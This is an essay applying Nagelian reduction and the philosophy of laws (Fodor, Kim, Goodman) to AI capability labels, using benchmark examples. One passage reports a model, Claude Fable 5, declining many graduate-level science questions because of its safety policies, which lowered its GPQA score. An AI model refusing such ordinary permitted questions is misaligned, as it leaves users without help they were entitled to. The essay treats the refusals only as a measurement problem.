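# Do AI capability labels form a theory that could be reduced?

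## Capability labels and the classical model of reduction

A capability label is a word or phrase, such as "reasoning", "coding ability" or "theory of mind", that people apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model because of how it performs on tasks. In the philosophy of science, reduction is the explanation of one body of scientific claims by another, usually one about smaller or more basic things. The textbook case is the explanation of the laws of heat by the mechanics of molecules. On the classical account, from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961), reduction works by deriving laws from other laws. An AI model is a mathematical function, and its developers can inspect every parameter in it, so people might expect talk of its reasoning to reduce to facts about those parameters, as talk of temperature reduced to facts about molecules. A reduction of the kind Nagel describes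 would be possible only if capability talk contains laws, so that has to be settled first.

### From test items to a label

Most capability labels now attach to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of such a model as a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a number for every token in its vocabulary. Other software turns those numbers into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone. They count everything around it, including the wording of the request and the rule for picking tokens, as part of what they call the background conditions of a test. They regard this boundary as largely a matter of convention.

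A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives a toy item from a test of reasoning, in which the model has to continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0 and any other answer as an error of 1. Averaging the errors over many such sequences gives a score for sequence continuation. Psychologists treat sequence continuation as one narrow task within reasoning, alongside logical syllogisms and planning problems. So concluding "this model can reason" from the score requires two inferences, one from the items on the test to the task as a whole and another from the task to the capability.

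In practice people cross both gaps quickly. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) credited it with "outperformance on scientific reasoning", citing its 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and its result on a physics benchmark. One of the firm's later leaderboards, for models that make decisions about documents, has a column headed "Capability" beside the name of each benchmark. The word "reasoning" stayed in use while the test behind it changed. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy evaluations and included a variant of the exam in the current index.

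### A score, a disposition and a hidden trait

The sentence "this model is good at reasoning" can describe a score, meaning that the model got so many items right on a certain day under certain settings. It can also describe a disposition, meaning that the model would succeed at reasoning tasks if it tried. Or it can mean that the model has a hidden trait that causes its scores. People often shift from one of these claims to another, but each needs different evidence.

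Two episodes from 2026 show how poorly a score can reflect a model's disposition. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on it until researchers changed two settings, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. On one game, the official leaderboard showed no leading model getting past the first level. With the new settings and the same parameters, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% on the benchmark, but only with a special test setup.

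In the other episode, Claude Fable 5 declined many science questions because of its safety policies. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing firm Vals AI handled these refusals on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The combined score was 93.18% when the firm passed refused questions to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the score was 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. The higher score includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one mixes inability with unwillingness, so neither is Fable 5's success rate on the questions it attempted, which is the number someone interested in its disposition would want.

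Even the score can be interpreted in more than one way. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, notes that average accuracy and estimated mastery of a list of skills are different quantities that evaluators cannot compare directly.

Treating a capability as a hidden trait is a still stronger claim. According to the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, whose account Freiesleben discusses, a test validly measures a trait only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Some recent work on AI evaluation uses similar language. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats it as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026)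 uses the phrase "latent dispositions", which suggests something behind the behaviour, although the paper defines its constructs through behaviour. A trait that caused a model's success at reasoning tasks would explain that success, whereas a disposition to succeed at them does little to explain it.

Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet defend the causal claim for language models. Researchers who study models' internals have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition or recalling facts about Paris, but he sees no robust mapping yet from internal structure to anything as broad as reasoning. Putting a capability label beside a score does not provide such a mapping. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes a related criticism of charts that call benchmark results "capabilities". It argues that a score counts as a capability only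 if the evaluation also accounts for each item's demands or difficulty.

### What it is for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin base their analysis on dispositions. They reach it by repairing a naive procedure, in which a tester asks a model one question and credits it with the ability if and only if the answer is right.

One right answer may be luck. One thought experiment uses a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of giving any correct answer that a real model gives, but nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. To show an ability, success has to be reliable across a range of questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures this directly by checking whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and small variations, according to Levytam (2026), in *Google Launches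 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*. The reliability required depends on the ability, and someone worried about hate speech, for example, may care about a single instance.

Failures can also mislead. Harding and Sharadin imagine an expert, Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries and does not lose this skill when the light is poor. Similarly, a model may fail under one prompt and succeed under another while its abilities stay the same. This suggests that a model is able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under *some* background conditions, which Harding and Sharadin take to be most practitioners' working assumption.

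They think it lets in too much, because reliable success can still be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised which vases are fake, or he may be picking out the worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Language models also memorise answers and rely on shortcuts. BERT, an early model, scored well on tests of whether a set of premises entails a conclusion, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset of causes and effects that researchers were using to study its causal reasoning.

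Their proposal therefore adds a condition about trying. Given some way of testing for a task, a model can do the task if and only if there is a set of background conditions under which this conditional holds reliably across the test questions: if the model tries to do the task, it succeeds. A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing the task. This does not assume that the model has intentions.

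Harding and Sharadin suggest testing the condition by altering the input. An output is directed at a task if it changes when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a user asks a model for the sum of 23 and 34 and gets 57. If the user had first told the model to say 57 whatever the question, replacing 23 with 24 would not change the answer, so the model was not adding. If the user had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, writing "plus" for the plus sign could change the answer, so again the model was not adding. The same check works for Freiesleben's item. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 is famous, so a model may have seen its next term thousands of times in training. Doubling every number gives 2, 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 26, and a model that is continuing the sequence should answer 42.

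A tester who follows the full protocol runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail the check for whether the model was trying, and looks for reliable success among the rest. The protocol has acknowledged limits. If the tester discards most outputs, little evidence remains. For tasks such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. No behavioural check can separate two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions, so deciding between them may require looking inside the model.

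The analysis yields a claim that generalizes over test questions but concerns only one model and one task. For example, "This model can continue number sequences" does not cover other models or anything else this model can do. Nagel's account of reduction needs a different sort of claim, such as "Models that can continue number sequences can also solve syllogisms."

### Nagel's model of reduction

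Nagel describes reduction as a relation between two sets of statements. The laws of the reduced theory (his "secondary science") are derived from premises supplied by the reducing theory (his "primary science"). Both theories must be stated explicitly, in terms with settled meanings. Nagel admits that working sciences seldom fully meet this standard.

Sometimes the two theories share a vocabulary, as when Galileo's laws of falling bodies became consequences of Newton's mechanics without any new terms. Reduction is harder when the laws of the reduced theory contain a term that the reducing theory lacks. "Temperature" appears in the laws of heat but not in the assumptions of mechanics, and, with some irrelevant exceptions, the conclusion of a valid deduction cannot contain a term that is missing from its premises. Nagel therefore sets two formal conditions. *Connectability* requires additional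 assumptions, which later writers call bridge laws, that link the missing term to terms of the reducing theory. *Derivability* requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory and the bridge laws.

A bridge law may be too weak for the derivation if it states only that A occurs whenever B occurs. A might also occur without B, so one cannot replace A by B in a law about A. For this reason, the textbook version that Esfeld, Sachse and Soom present in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* requires a biconditional: something falls under the concept of the reduced theory if and only if it falls under the matching concept of the reducing theory.

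Nagel's worked example is the ideal gas law, also called the Boyle-Charles law:

pV = kT

Here p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its absolute temperature and k a constant for a given mass of gas. Kinetic theory, the reducing theory, treats the gas as a very large number of tiny elastic spheres that obey Newton's laws and exert forces only when they collide with each other or with the walls. Nagel adds the statistical assumption that a molecule is equally likely to be in any small cell of position and velocity, so no direction of motion is favoured.

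He skips the algebra, but it is short. Take a cubical box of side L containing N molecules of mass m. A molecule that strikes a wall at speed v and bounces straight back gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It returns after a time 2L/v, so its average push on the wall is mv²/L. Add up the pushes of all the molecules, counting only the part of each one's motion that points at the wall, and divide by the wall's area, L². Because no direction is favoured, that part accounts on average for a third of the squared speed. With ⟨v²⟩ for the average squared speed, the result is

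pV = (1/3)Nm⟨v²⟩ = 2E/3

where E is the kinetic energy of all the molecules together. (Nagel calls E the mean kinetic energy. The equation comes out right if E is the mean per molecule multiplied by N.)

Temperature has not yet appeared. The mechanical result resembles the gas law, and the resemblance suggests the missing link:

kT = 2E/3

This bridge law lets us replace 2E/3 with kT and obtain pV = kT. Anderson's *The Reduction of Theories* sets the three equations side by side, which shows how much the derivation depends on the bridge law.

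Nagel argues that the statement linking temperature to the energy of a gas's molecules, E, may be a convention or a factual hypothesis, depending on how one sets out the theory. It may be a convention that first connects E to measurement. It may instead be a factual hypothesis, because one can also calculate E from other data, such as the viscosity of the gas, and then check whether temperature varies with it. He denies that the statement explains what "temperature" means, since a person who says that the milk is at 10 degrees is not talking about molecules. He is also firm that redefinition does not avoid the problem. A physicist may decide to use "temperature" to mean molecular energy, but the old law was about what thermometers measure, so someone must still show that the two vary together. Similarly, a researcher who redefined "reasoning" as the activity of some circuit in a model would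 still have to show that this activity is connected to what other people had been using the word for.

The formal conditions are easy to meet if one may choose any premises, so Nagel adds non-formal ones. The assumptions of the reducing theory need independent support, and the reduction should correct or extend the laws being reduced. He writes that kinetic theory would be "dead wood" if only the gas law followed from it. But physicists could drop the assumption that molecules have no size and do not attract each other, and derive van der Waals' law, which describes real gases better. The reduction also connected separate laws. A constant in several of the gas laws turned out to depend on the number of molecules in a litre of gas, and physicists could calculate that number independently from Brownian motion or crystal structure, with results that agreed.

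Nagel also insists that claims about reducibility must specify a date. Thermodynamics reduces to the statistical mechanics that followed Ludwig Boltzmann's work, but not to the mechanics of 1700. A young science may also have more urgent tasks than reduction. Nagel suggests that a physical and chemical theory of organisms would have been of little use to botanists who still lacked a systematic classification of plants. AI evaluation shows some signs of being at that stage. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), for example, sorts the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills.

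### Laws without a theory

Nagel's definition of reduction requires deriving the "experimental laws" of the reduced science, and its theory only "if it has an adequate theory". An experimental law is a regularity stated in observable or measurable terms, such as the gas law, and Nagel says that a science will generally have some whether or not it has a comprehensive theory. Summaries of Nagel usually describe the reduction of one *theory* to another, which is more demanding. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) puts his core idea that way, and Esfeld and colleagues begin by assuming a mature theory whose concepts pick out natural kinds and which contains laws or law-like generalizations. Under Nagel's own definition, showing that capability labels do not form a theory is not enough to show that there is nothing to reduce. One would also have to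 show that no experimental laws contain them.

Nagel distinguishes a science's theoretical postulates and experimental laws from its observation statements, which record particular events. His example is the total eclipse seen in Brazil on 29 May 1919. "Claude Opus 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam" is also an observation statement. A leaderboard with hundreds of rows contains hundreds of them, and adding rows does not turn them into a law, though it may give somebody the data to find one.

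His remarks on thermometers suggest what such a discovery would do for the labels. Someone who knows temperature only as the reading of a mercury thermometer cannot make sense of "15,000 degrees", because the instrument vaporizes long before that point. The word gets its wider use through laws that relate the thermometer to other instruments, such as thermocouples. Similarly, if "reasoning" means only a score on one benchmark, then talk of a model's reasoning in a courtroom or a laboratory makes no sense. Regularities connecting that benchmark with other tests, and with performance outside tests, would give the word a wider use.

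### The sceptical argument

The case against reducing capability talk can now be put in three lines:

1. To reduce one body of claims to another is to derive its laws from those of the other, with the help of bridge laws.
2. Talk of AI capabilities has no laws of its own.
3. So there is nothing in it to reduce.

The first premise loosely states Nagel's definition of reduction. The second is plausible because of how people use the labels. Many apparent generalizations about capabilities are empty. If a model is labeled a "strong reasoner" because it scores well on reasoning benchmarks, then "strong reasoners score well on reasoning benchmarks" adds nothing. Generalizations with more content often come from the study of people. Freiesleben would start from a model of human cognition in which reasoning goes together with working memory, and he cites studies suggesting that some language models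 score extremely high on one and very low on the other. Until someone establishes such a relation for language models, it is at best borrowed from psychology, and Nagel does not require a reduction to derive laws that a science borrows from another.

This conclusion still allows researchers to explain a particular output or score by what happens inside a model. The sceptic about capability talk denies that there is a science of capabilities. This differs from the "irreducibility" claimed by biologists who defended the autonomy of their science, since they thought that biology had its own categories and explanations that physics could not replace. Claims about reducibility also need a date. The premise about laws describes the field in 2026 and could become false.

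One reply is that capability talk does have laws. The candidates include formulas that relate a model's size to its performance, correlations among benchmarks, scales that match ability against difficulty, and regular effects that training in one skill has on another. A more guarded reply is that some of these are genuine laws but are too few, or too dependent on current models, to support more than a piecemeal reduction. Whether either reply succeeds depends on what separates a law from a pattern that merely happens to hold.

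One could also reject the opening premise and hold that reduction does not need laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* reports the objection that Nagel's model is too narrow, because biology and neuroscience seem to be candidates for reduction but lack full-fledged theories. It also describes several rival models. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends Nagel's analysis as the right one for relations between theories. The objection has less force against Nagel's own wording than against the textbook version, because his wording already covers a science that has experimental laws but no theory. It still applies in full to any field that has neither.

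## What makes a generalization a law

Philosophers have no agreed definition of a law of nature. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, took the natural kinds of a science to be the classes that figure in its laws, and conceded that he could not say independently what a law is. Philosophers agree more about what people can do with a law that they cannot do with other true generalizations, and that is enough to judge most proposed laws.

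### Truths that are not laws

Some generalizations are true by accident. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim 1992) gives the example "All the coins in my pockets are copper". The owner can check this by emptying the pockets, but it is no evidence about any other coin. A generalization about the whole universe can also be true by accident. There is probably no solid gold sphere a mile across anywhere, and there is no such sphere of uranium-235 either. The two claims have the same form, but only the first is accidental. A lump of uranium-235 would explode long before it was a mile wide, whereas only a shortage of gold prevents the gold sphere.

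Other generalizations are true by definition. "Good reasoners pass reasoning tests" is one of these if models count as good reasoners only when they pass the tests. It could be a discovery if people identified good reasoners another way, such as by having lawyers grade the models' written arguments, and then found that the good reasoners also passed the tests.

A curve can fit the data without expressing a law. For any twenty points at different horizontal positions, some polynomial of degree nineteen or less passes through all of them exactly. Since this is true whatever the data are, such a fit gives no reason to trust the curve at a twenty-first point. A formula that fits twenty points with only one adjustable constant is more impressive, but it still has to be tested on new measurements.

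Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). For Popper, a law is a universal statement about what happens whenever certain conditions hold. The statement that a population is growing is a historical statement about a particular place and period. Growth that has lasted for centuries can stop within a decade, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Laws may explain the trend, given those conditions, but someone who projects the trend forward without knowing the conditions is assuming that they will continue.

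A trend can still be a clue to something more general. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, repeats Philip Kitcher's example of John Arbuthnot, who found in the early eighteenth century that boys had outnumbered girls among London births in each of 82 years. If boys and girls were equally likely to be in the majority, the chance of this would be 1 in 2⁸². The pattern was almost certainly not luck, but Arbuthnot's record covered only one city. R. A. Fisher later explained the pattern by conditions that make a surplus of male births advantageous, and these conditions can occur in other places and centuries. Kitcher points out that tracing the chemistry of every conception in London would have reproduced the totals but left them looking like a coincidence.

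Something can be physically necessary without being a law. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, describes a machine that drops a box of candy when someone inserts coins. Given the exact arrangement of its particles, and leaving aside quantum effects and outside disturbances, physics entails that the candy will come out. Block calls such facts "apparatus necessities" because they belong to one apparatus. A trained AI model is a fixed function, so the numbers it returns for a given input are necessary in much the same way, and nothing follows from this about any other model.

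### Counterfactuals, projection and intervention

Philosophers say that laws support counterfactuals, meaning that we can use a law to infer what would have happened in cases that never arose. Copper expands when heated, so an unheated piece of copper would have expanded if someone had heated it. Accidental generalizations don't support such inferences. Even if every coin in a pocket is copper, a silver coin would have stayed silver if someone had put it there.

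In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman connected whether a generalization is a law with how evidence supports it. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some reason to expect that the next piece will too, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect that the next man is. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect the same of new ones.

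Goodman also showed that logical form cannot explain the difference. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Yet nobody would expect the emeralds first examined in 2101 to be blue. As Loewer explains, Goodman thought that projectibility depends on a predicate's history of use in a scientific community, while Fodor thought it depends on whether the predicate refers to a natural kind. On Goodman's view, a word like "reasoning" has an advantage because people have long used it to make predictions, but nearly all of those predictions were about other people.

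James Woodward's criterion is invariance under intervention. A generalization that links X to Y is invariant if it still holds when someone changes X by a means that could affect Y only through X. Past instances give reason to expect a storm when a barometer falls, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm, because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure. Invariance can be partial. A spring's pull is proportional to how far someone stretches it, until the spring deforms. Within that range, one can set the pull by choosing the stretch, so the rule is more than a correlation even though it fails beyond the range.

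### Laws with exceptions

Most generalizations outside basic physics have exceptions. Fodor's main example is Gresham's law. If two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the better kind until only the worse kind circulates. A government that searched houses for gold might prevent this, so economists state the law *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal").

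Adding "ceteris paribus" to a claim can make it worthless. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2018), in *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation*, describe two readings on which this happens, which they call Empty and Boring. On the Empty reading, "ceteris paribus, Fs cause Gs" means that Fs cause Gs under conditions that are left blank, so it makes no claim. On the Boring reading, it means that Fs cause Gs under some conditions or other, which is bound to be true because it amounts to saying that Fs cause Gs unless they don't.

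They adopt a remedy from Michael Strevens, who takes "ceteris paribus" to refer to a particular mechanism. "Ceteris paribus, pressing the lever flushes the cistern" then means that pressing the lever causes flushing by way of the cistern's mechanism, if the cistern is full and the mechanism is working properly. That claim could be false. People can also use the rule without understanding plumbing, because they learn to recognise the right sort of device and avoid what would damage it.

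Strevens's remedy works only if one mechanism produces the behaviour in all or almost all the cases people had in mind when they framed the law. If several mechanisms produce it and none is dominant, the phrase has nothing definite to refer to. This could easily happen with a capability label, because two models may reach the same score in different ways.

### Five tests

The discussion so far suggests five tests for a proposed regularity:

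1. Could it be false while its words keep their meanings?
2. Does it cover an open class of cases, rather than a finite list or one place and period, and does it hold for cases that nobody used in arriving at it?
3. Do instances from one part of its range give reason to expect the same in the other parts?
4. Does it continue to hold when someone changes the conditions, and, if it is a causal claim, when someone changes the supposed cause? Over what range?
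5. Can anyone recognise the conditions for an exception other than by seeing the prediction fail?

None of these tests requires an explanation of why the regularity holds, because requiring one would exclude the laws that a reduction is supposed to explain.

### Balmer's formula

In 1885 Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, published a formula for the wavelengths of four lines in the visible spectrum of hydrogen:

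λ = Bm²/(m² − 4), for m = 3, 4, 5 and 6

Here λ is the wavelength and B is a constant of about 364.56 nanometres. The formula gives wavelengths of 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1 nanometres, which differ from the measurements Balmer used by at most about one part in 40,000. He had no physical explanation for the formula. It could have been numerology, found by trying fractions until four fitted.

The tests show that Balmer's formula was more than that. Anyone could measure the wavelengths without using the formula, so it could have been false. Balmer calculated a fifth line, for m = 7, at about 397.0 nanometres before he learned that astronomers had already photographed it in starlight. They had also photographed further lines in the ultraviolet, which fitted the formula too. Measurements of hydrogen in a laboratory tube were therefore a good guide to hydrogen in a star. Nobody in 1885 could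 set the value of m the way one sets the stretch of a spring, but experimenters could change the amount of gas or the light source and find the lines in the same places. Physicists later discovered that strong magnetic or electric fields split the lines, but they could measure a field without looking at the spectrum.

So the formula was an experimental law, though its vocabulary contained little beyond "hydrogen", "wavelength" and whole numbers. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived it. In the textbook version of his model, the single electron of a hydrogen atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in which its angular momentum is a whole multiple of h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. Together with the electrical attraction between electron and nucleus, this gives orbit n an energy of −A/n². The constant A depends only on h, the strength of the electrical force,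 and the mass and charge of the electron. When the electron drops from orbit m to orbit 2, the atom emits the difference in energy as light. A quantum of light with wavelength λ has energy hc/λ, where c is the speed of light, so

hc/λ = A(1/4 − 1/m²)

and therefore

λ = (4hc/A) · m²/(m² − 4)

This is Balmer's formula, with B equal to 4hc/A. Bohr calculated the constant from separate measurements of h and the electron, and his value was within about 6% of what spectroscopists had observed. The bridge law gives m a physical meaning that it lacked in Balmer's formula, as the number of the orbit from which the electron falls. Bohr's model also met Nagel's requirement that a reduction extend or correct what it reduces. It covered the series of lines produced when electrons fall to other orbits, and it attributed to helium some lines that astronomers had attributed to hydrogen.

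A thin vocabulary is therefore no obstacle to reduction. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of cooks, who know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and the cooks' law follows. The reduction works even though cookery has no theory of matter. A sceptic about capability talk therefore has to show that no regularity stated in it passes the tests for a law, because pointing to its thin vocabulary is not enough.

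### Tide tables and a leaderboard

Accurate prediction is not enough to make a generalization a law, as tide tables show. An oceanographer records the water level at a port, typically for a year, and treats it as a sum of regular waves. Astronomers can calculate the periods of these waves from the motions of the Sun and Moon. At most ports the largest wave has a period of about 12 hours 25 minutes. The oceanographer estimates each wave's height and timing from the record, then adds the waves together to predict high water for years ahead.

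The heights and timings in a tide table apply to one port. They may be wrong for the next bay, and if engineers build a barrage across the harbour mouth, someone has to measure them again. "High water at this port follows this table" therefore fails the tests of openness and intervention, however good its forecasts are. The laws behind the table are those of gravitation and fluid motion, and they explain why the same method works at every port while the numbers differ.

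On a hypothetical leaderboard of 200 AI models, all 40 that score above 80% on a coding benchmark also score above 70% on a mathematics benchmark. The two benchmarks have different questions, so the pattern did not have to hold. But it describes only those 40 models, much as the sentence about copper describes only some coins. To make it a candidate for a law, we have to extend it to *any* model that scores above 80% on coding, and then test it on new models.

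Ten more models that fit the rule would be weak evidence about a model trained on code alone if they came from the same few companies, which train on similar mixtures of code and mathematics. A better test would be to take a model below both thresholds and train it on coding problems until it passes 80%. If its mathematics score doesn't change, then a high coding score in the earlier models was like the barometer, a sign that the developer had probably trained them in mathematics too. Calling a counterexample's training unusual is a valid defence of the rule only if one can recognise unusual training without looking at the mathematics score.

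### Fodor's laws above physics

The things that count as money, or as reasoning, may have little in common physically. Fodor argued that terms for such things can still appear in laws, and that those laws need not reduce to physics.

Fodor granted that every monetary exchange is a physical event, but the exchange may involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. A bridge law for "monetary exchange" would have to link it to a physical description covering all of these, along with every other physically possible form of money. That description would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor denied that such a list would be a natural kind of physics. He thought it a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat.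 So Gresham's law could be a law even though no law of physics corresponds to it.

His account also explains why such laws have exceptions. Most physical forms of the cause lead, by physical law, to some physical form of the effect. When one does not, the economic law has an exception even though the physical laws have none. An economist could remove the exceptions by writing a separate law for every physical form of money, but would then have no law about money in general.

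Fodor allowed that physics could explain, case by case, how events come to conform to Gresham's law, and he thought that providing such explanations was the real point of reduction. Block observes that they reduce the law in one sense but not in another, and he sees little interest in arguing over which is right.

Fodor's argument is useful for talk about AI capabilities, but it is conditional. He asks readers to suppose that Gresham's law, or some other generalization of economics, is true. Similarly, if there are laws about reasoning in AI models, the variety of the mechanisms need not count against them, but whether there are such laws has to be found out separately. Fodor says that not every description of an event has a corresponding law. For example, no science has a law about things being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, though this has happened to many things.

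### Kim's argument from jade

Jaegwon Kim accepted that different physical states can constitute, or "realize", the same mental state in different creatures. He concluded that there would then be no general laws about that mental state. He compared it to jade, which people once took for a single mineral. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures.

Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite, so "Jade is green" combines two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Kim supposes that all observed jade has been green. "Jade is green" then looks like a well-confirmed law, and it even supports counterfactuals, since anything that was jade would be one of the two minerals and each is green by law. But if records showed that every sample was jadeite, nobody would still think the samples supported the claim about nephrite.

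In Block's medical version, ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, each of whom is also a person with "arthritis or lupus". If that phrase were projectible, the same records would show that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although the study included none. Kim has no objection to "or" in a phrase like "African or non-African emeralds", because the two groups are alike in the relevant ways.

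His direct argument against general laws about mental states has four premises:

1. A creature has a mental state only by having some physical state that realizes it, and regularities among mental states hold because of the laws that govern their realizers.
2. Each instance of a mental state has the same causal powers as the physical state that realizes it on that occasion.
3. Things belong to one scientific kind only insofar as they have similar causal powers.
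4. The realizers of a mental state have different causal powers.

Kim argues that the instances of a mental state do not form one scientific kind, because each instance inherits its causal powers from its realizer and the realizers differ. He adds that causal powers involve laws and that laws are projectible regularities, so a term for such a state cannot figure in laws. He defends the first premise by arguing that new powers would otherwise appear at the higher level with no basis in the lower one. He can cite his opponents for the second, since they insist that the realizers are varied. If Fodor rejects the list of realizers as too mixed to be a kind, Kim asks why pain, which occurs in exactly the same cases, is any less mixed.

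According to Kim, there could be one theory of pain in humans and another of pain in Martians, and each could reduce to the physiology of its own species. Kim calls these local reductions. There would be no single science of pain, but Kim does not conclude that psychology is a pseudoscience.

Temperature is a difficult case for this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that temperature is one thing in a gas, another in a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, and another in a plasma. Even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Kim could treat these as local reductions. Yet some laws about temperature hold across these cases, such as the law that heat left to itself flows from hotter things to colder ones. Realizers that differ in many ways may still be alike in the way that matters to a particular law. A more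 defensible version of Kim's conclusion is that a term fails to project, *for a given generalization*, when its realizers differ in ways that affect that generalization.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose models A and B both correctly answer all 1,000 questions on a benchmark of three-digit multiplication. A has memorised the answers, while B multiplies digit by digit and carries. Someone proposes the law that models with full marks on this benchmark can also multiply four-digit numbers. Seeing fifty models that work like B do this would give no reason to expect that A can. "Gets full marks on this benchmark" covers two different mechanisms, as "jade" covers two minerals, and whether the prediction comes true depends on which mechanism a model uses.

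One solution is to apply the label more strictly. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, A cannot multiply, because its outputs would fail their check for whether it was trying to do the task. The ability to multiply might then avoid the jade problem, even though the score would have it.

This does not help with models that all have the ability. Suppose model C estimates the size of the product by one procedure, works out its last digits by another, and combines the results. B and C may both do worse as the numbers get longer, and a generalization about length would then cover both. If only C tends to get the middle digits wrong, its mistakes give no reason to expect the same of B. Kim's argument undermines the generalization about middle digits but not the one about length. Finding out how many generalizations of each kind a label supports requires testing models that work in different ways.

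### Fodor's reply

Fodor (1997) answered Kim in *Special sciences*. According to Loewer, his reply depends on rejecting Kim's assumption that if "pain" and the list of its physical realizers must apply to exactly the same cases, then either both are projectible or neither is. Fodor objects that confirmation depends on which predicates people use, not only on what those predicates cover, so "pain" could be projectible while the list is not.

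Block thinks this depends on what "projectible" means. If projectibility concerns what a person has reason to believe, Fodor is right, because someone may not know that the two descriptions always apply together. Kim needs an objective notion of support, which holds between evidence and hypothesis whether or not anyone knows about it.

Fodor also argued, in a passage that Loewer quotes, that the existence of the sciences "testifies to reliable macro-level regularities" whose mechanisms are often physically varied. He admitted that he could not explain why so many complicated movements of particles converge on stable patterns. But he held that philosophical argument cannot settle whether there are laws about pain, because the answer depends on what the world is like. The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues, however, that the case for widespread multiple realization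 is much weaker than Fodor assumed.

Loewer rejects part of Fodor's view. He argues that if physics already fixes everything that happens, then laws of economics that exist over and above those of physics are redundant. He describes a more modest view, on which the special sciences use their own vocabulary to describe patterns that the laws of physics produce. Either view allows laws about capabilities. If models built in very different ways all showed the same regularity, that would be good evidence that their mechanisms are alike in the relevant respect, and the premise that they differ would no longer count against that regularity.

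### Splitting the term

Esfeld and colleagues try to keep the general term and also reduce it. They object that Kim's local reductions rely on hybrid terms such as "pain in humans", which psychology cannot construct from its own vocabulary because "human" marks a difference in physical make-up. A theory made up of such terms no longer includes what human pain and octopus pain have in common.

They propose dividing a term by differences in function instead. If a term F has two kinds of realizer, P1 and P2, that produce its defining effect by different mechanisms, the realizers will also have different side effects, and in some environment the difference will be detectable in F's own vocabulary. One can therefore use that vocabulary to divide the instances of F into two sub-types, F1 and F2, according to their side effects. F1 applies exactly where P1 does, and F2 exactly where P2 does, so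 Nagel's biconditional bridge laws are available again. One derives the laws about F1 and F2, then leaves out the side effects to recover the law about F.

In their example from genetics, two genes with different DNA sequences can have the same visible effect in ordinary conditions but affect an organism's survival differently in some other environment. A biologist can describe the difference in survival without mentioning molecules and use it to define two sub-types of a gene.

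A tester could separate models A and B in the same way. One sub-type would contain models that answer the benchmark's questions correctly but fail when someone changes the digits, and the other would contain models that answer both versions correctly. Both definitions refer only to questions and answers. To separate B from C, the tester could use the pattern of mistakes.

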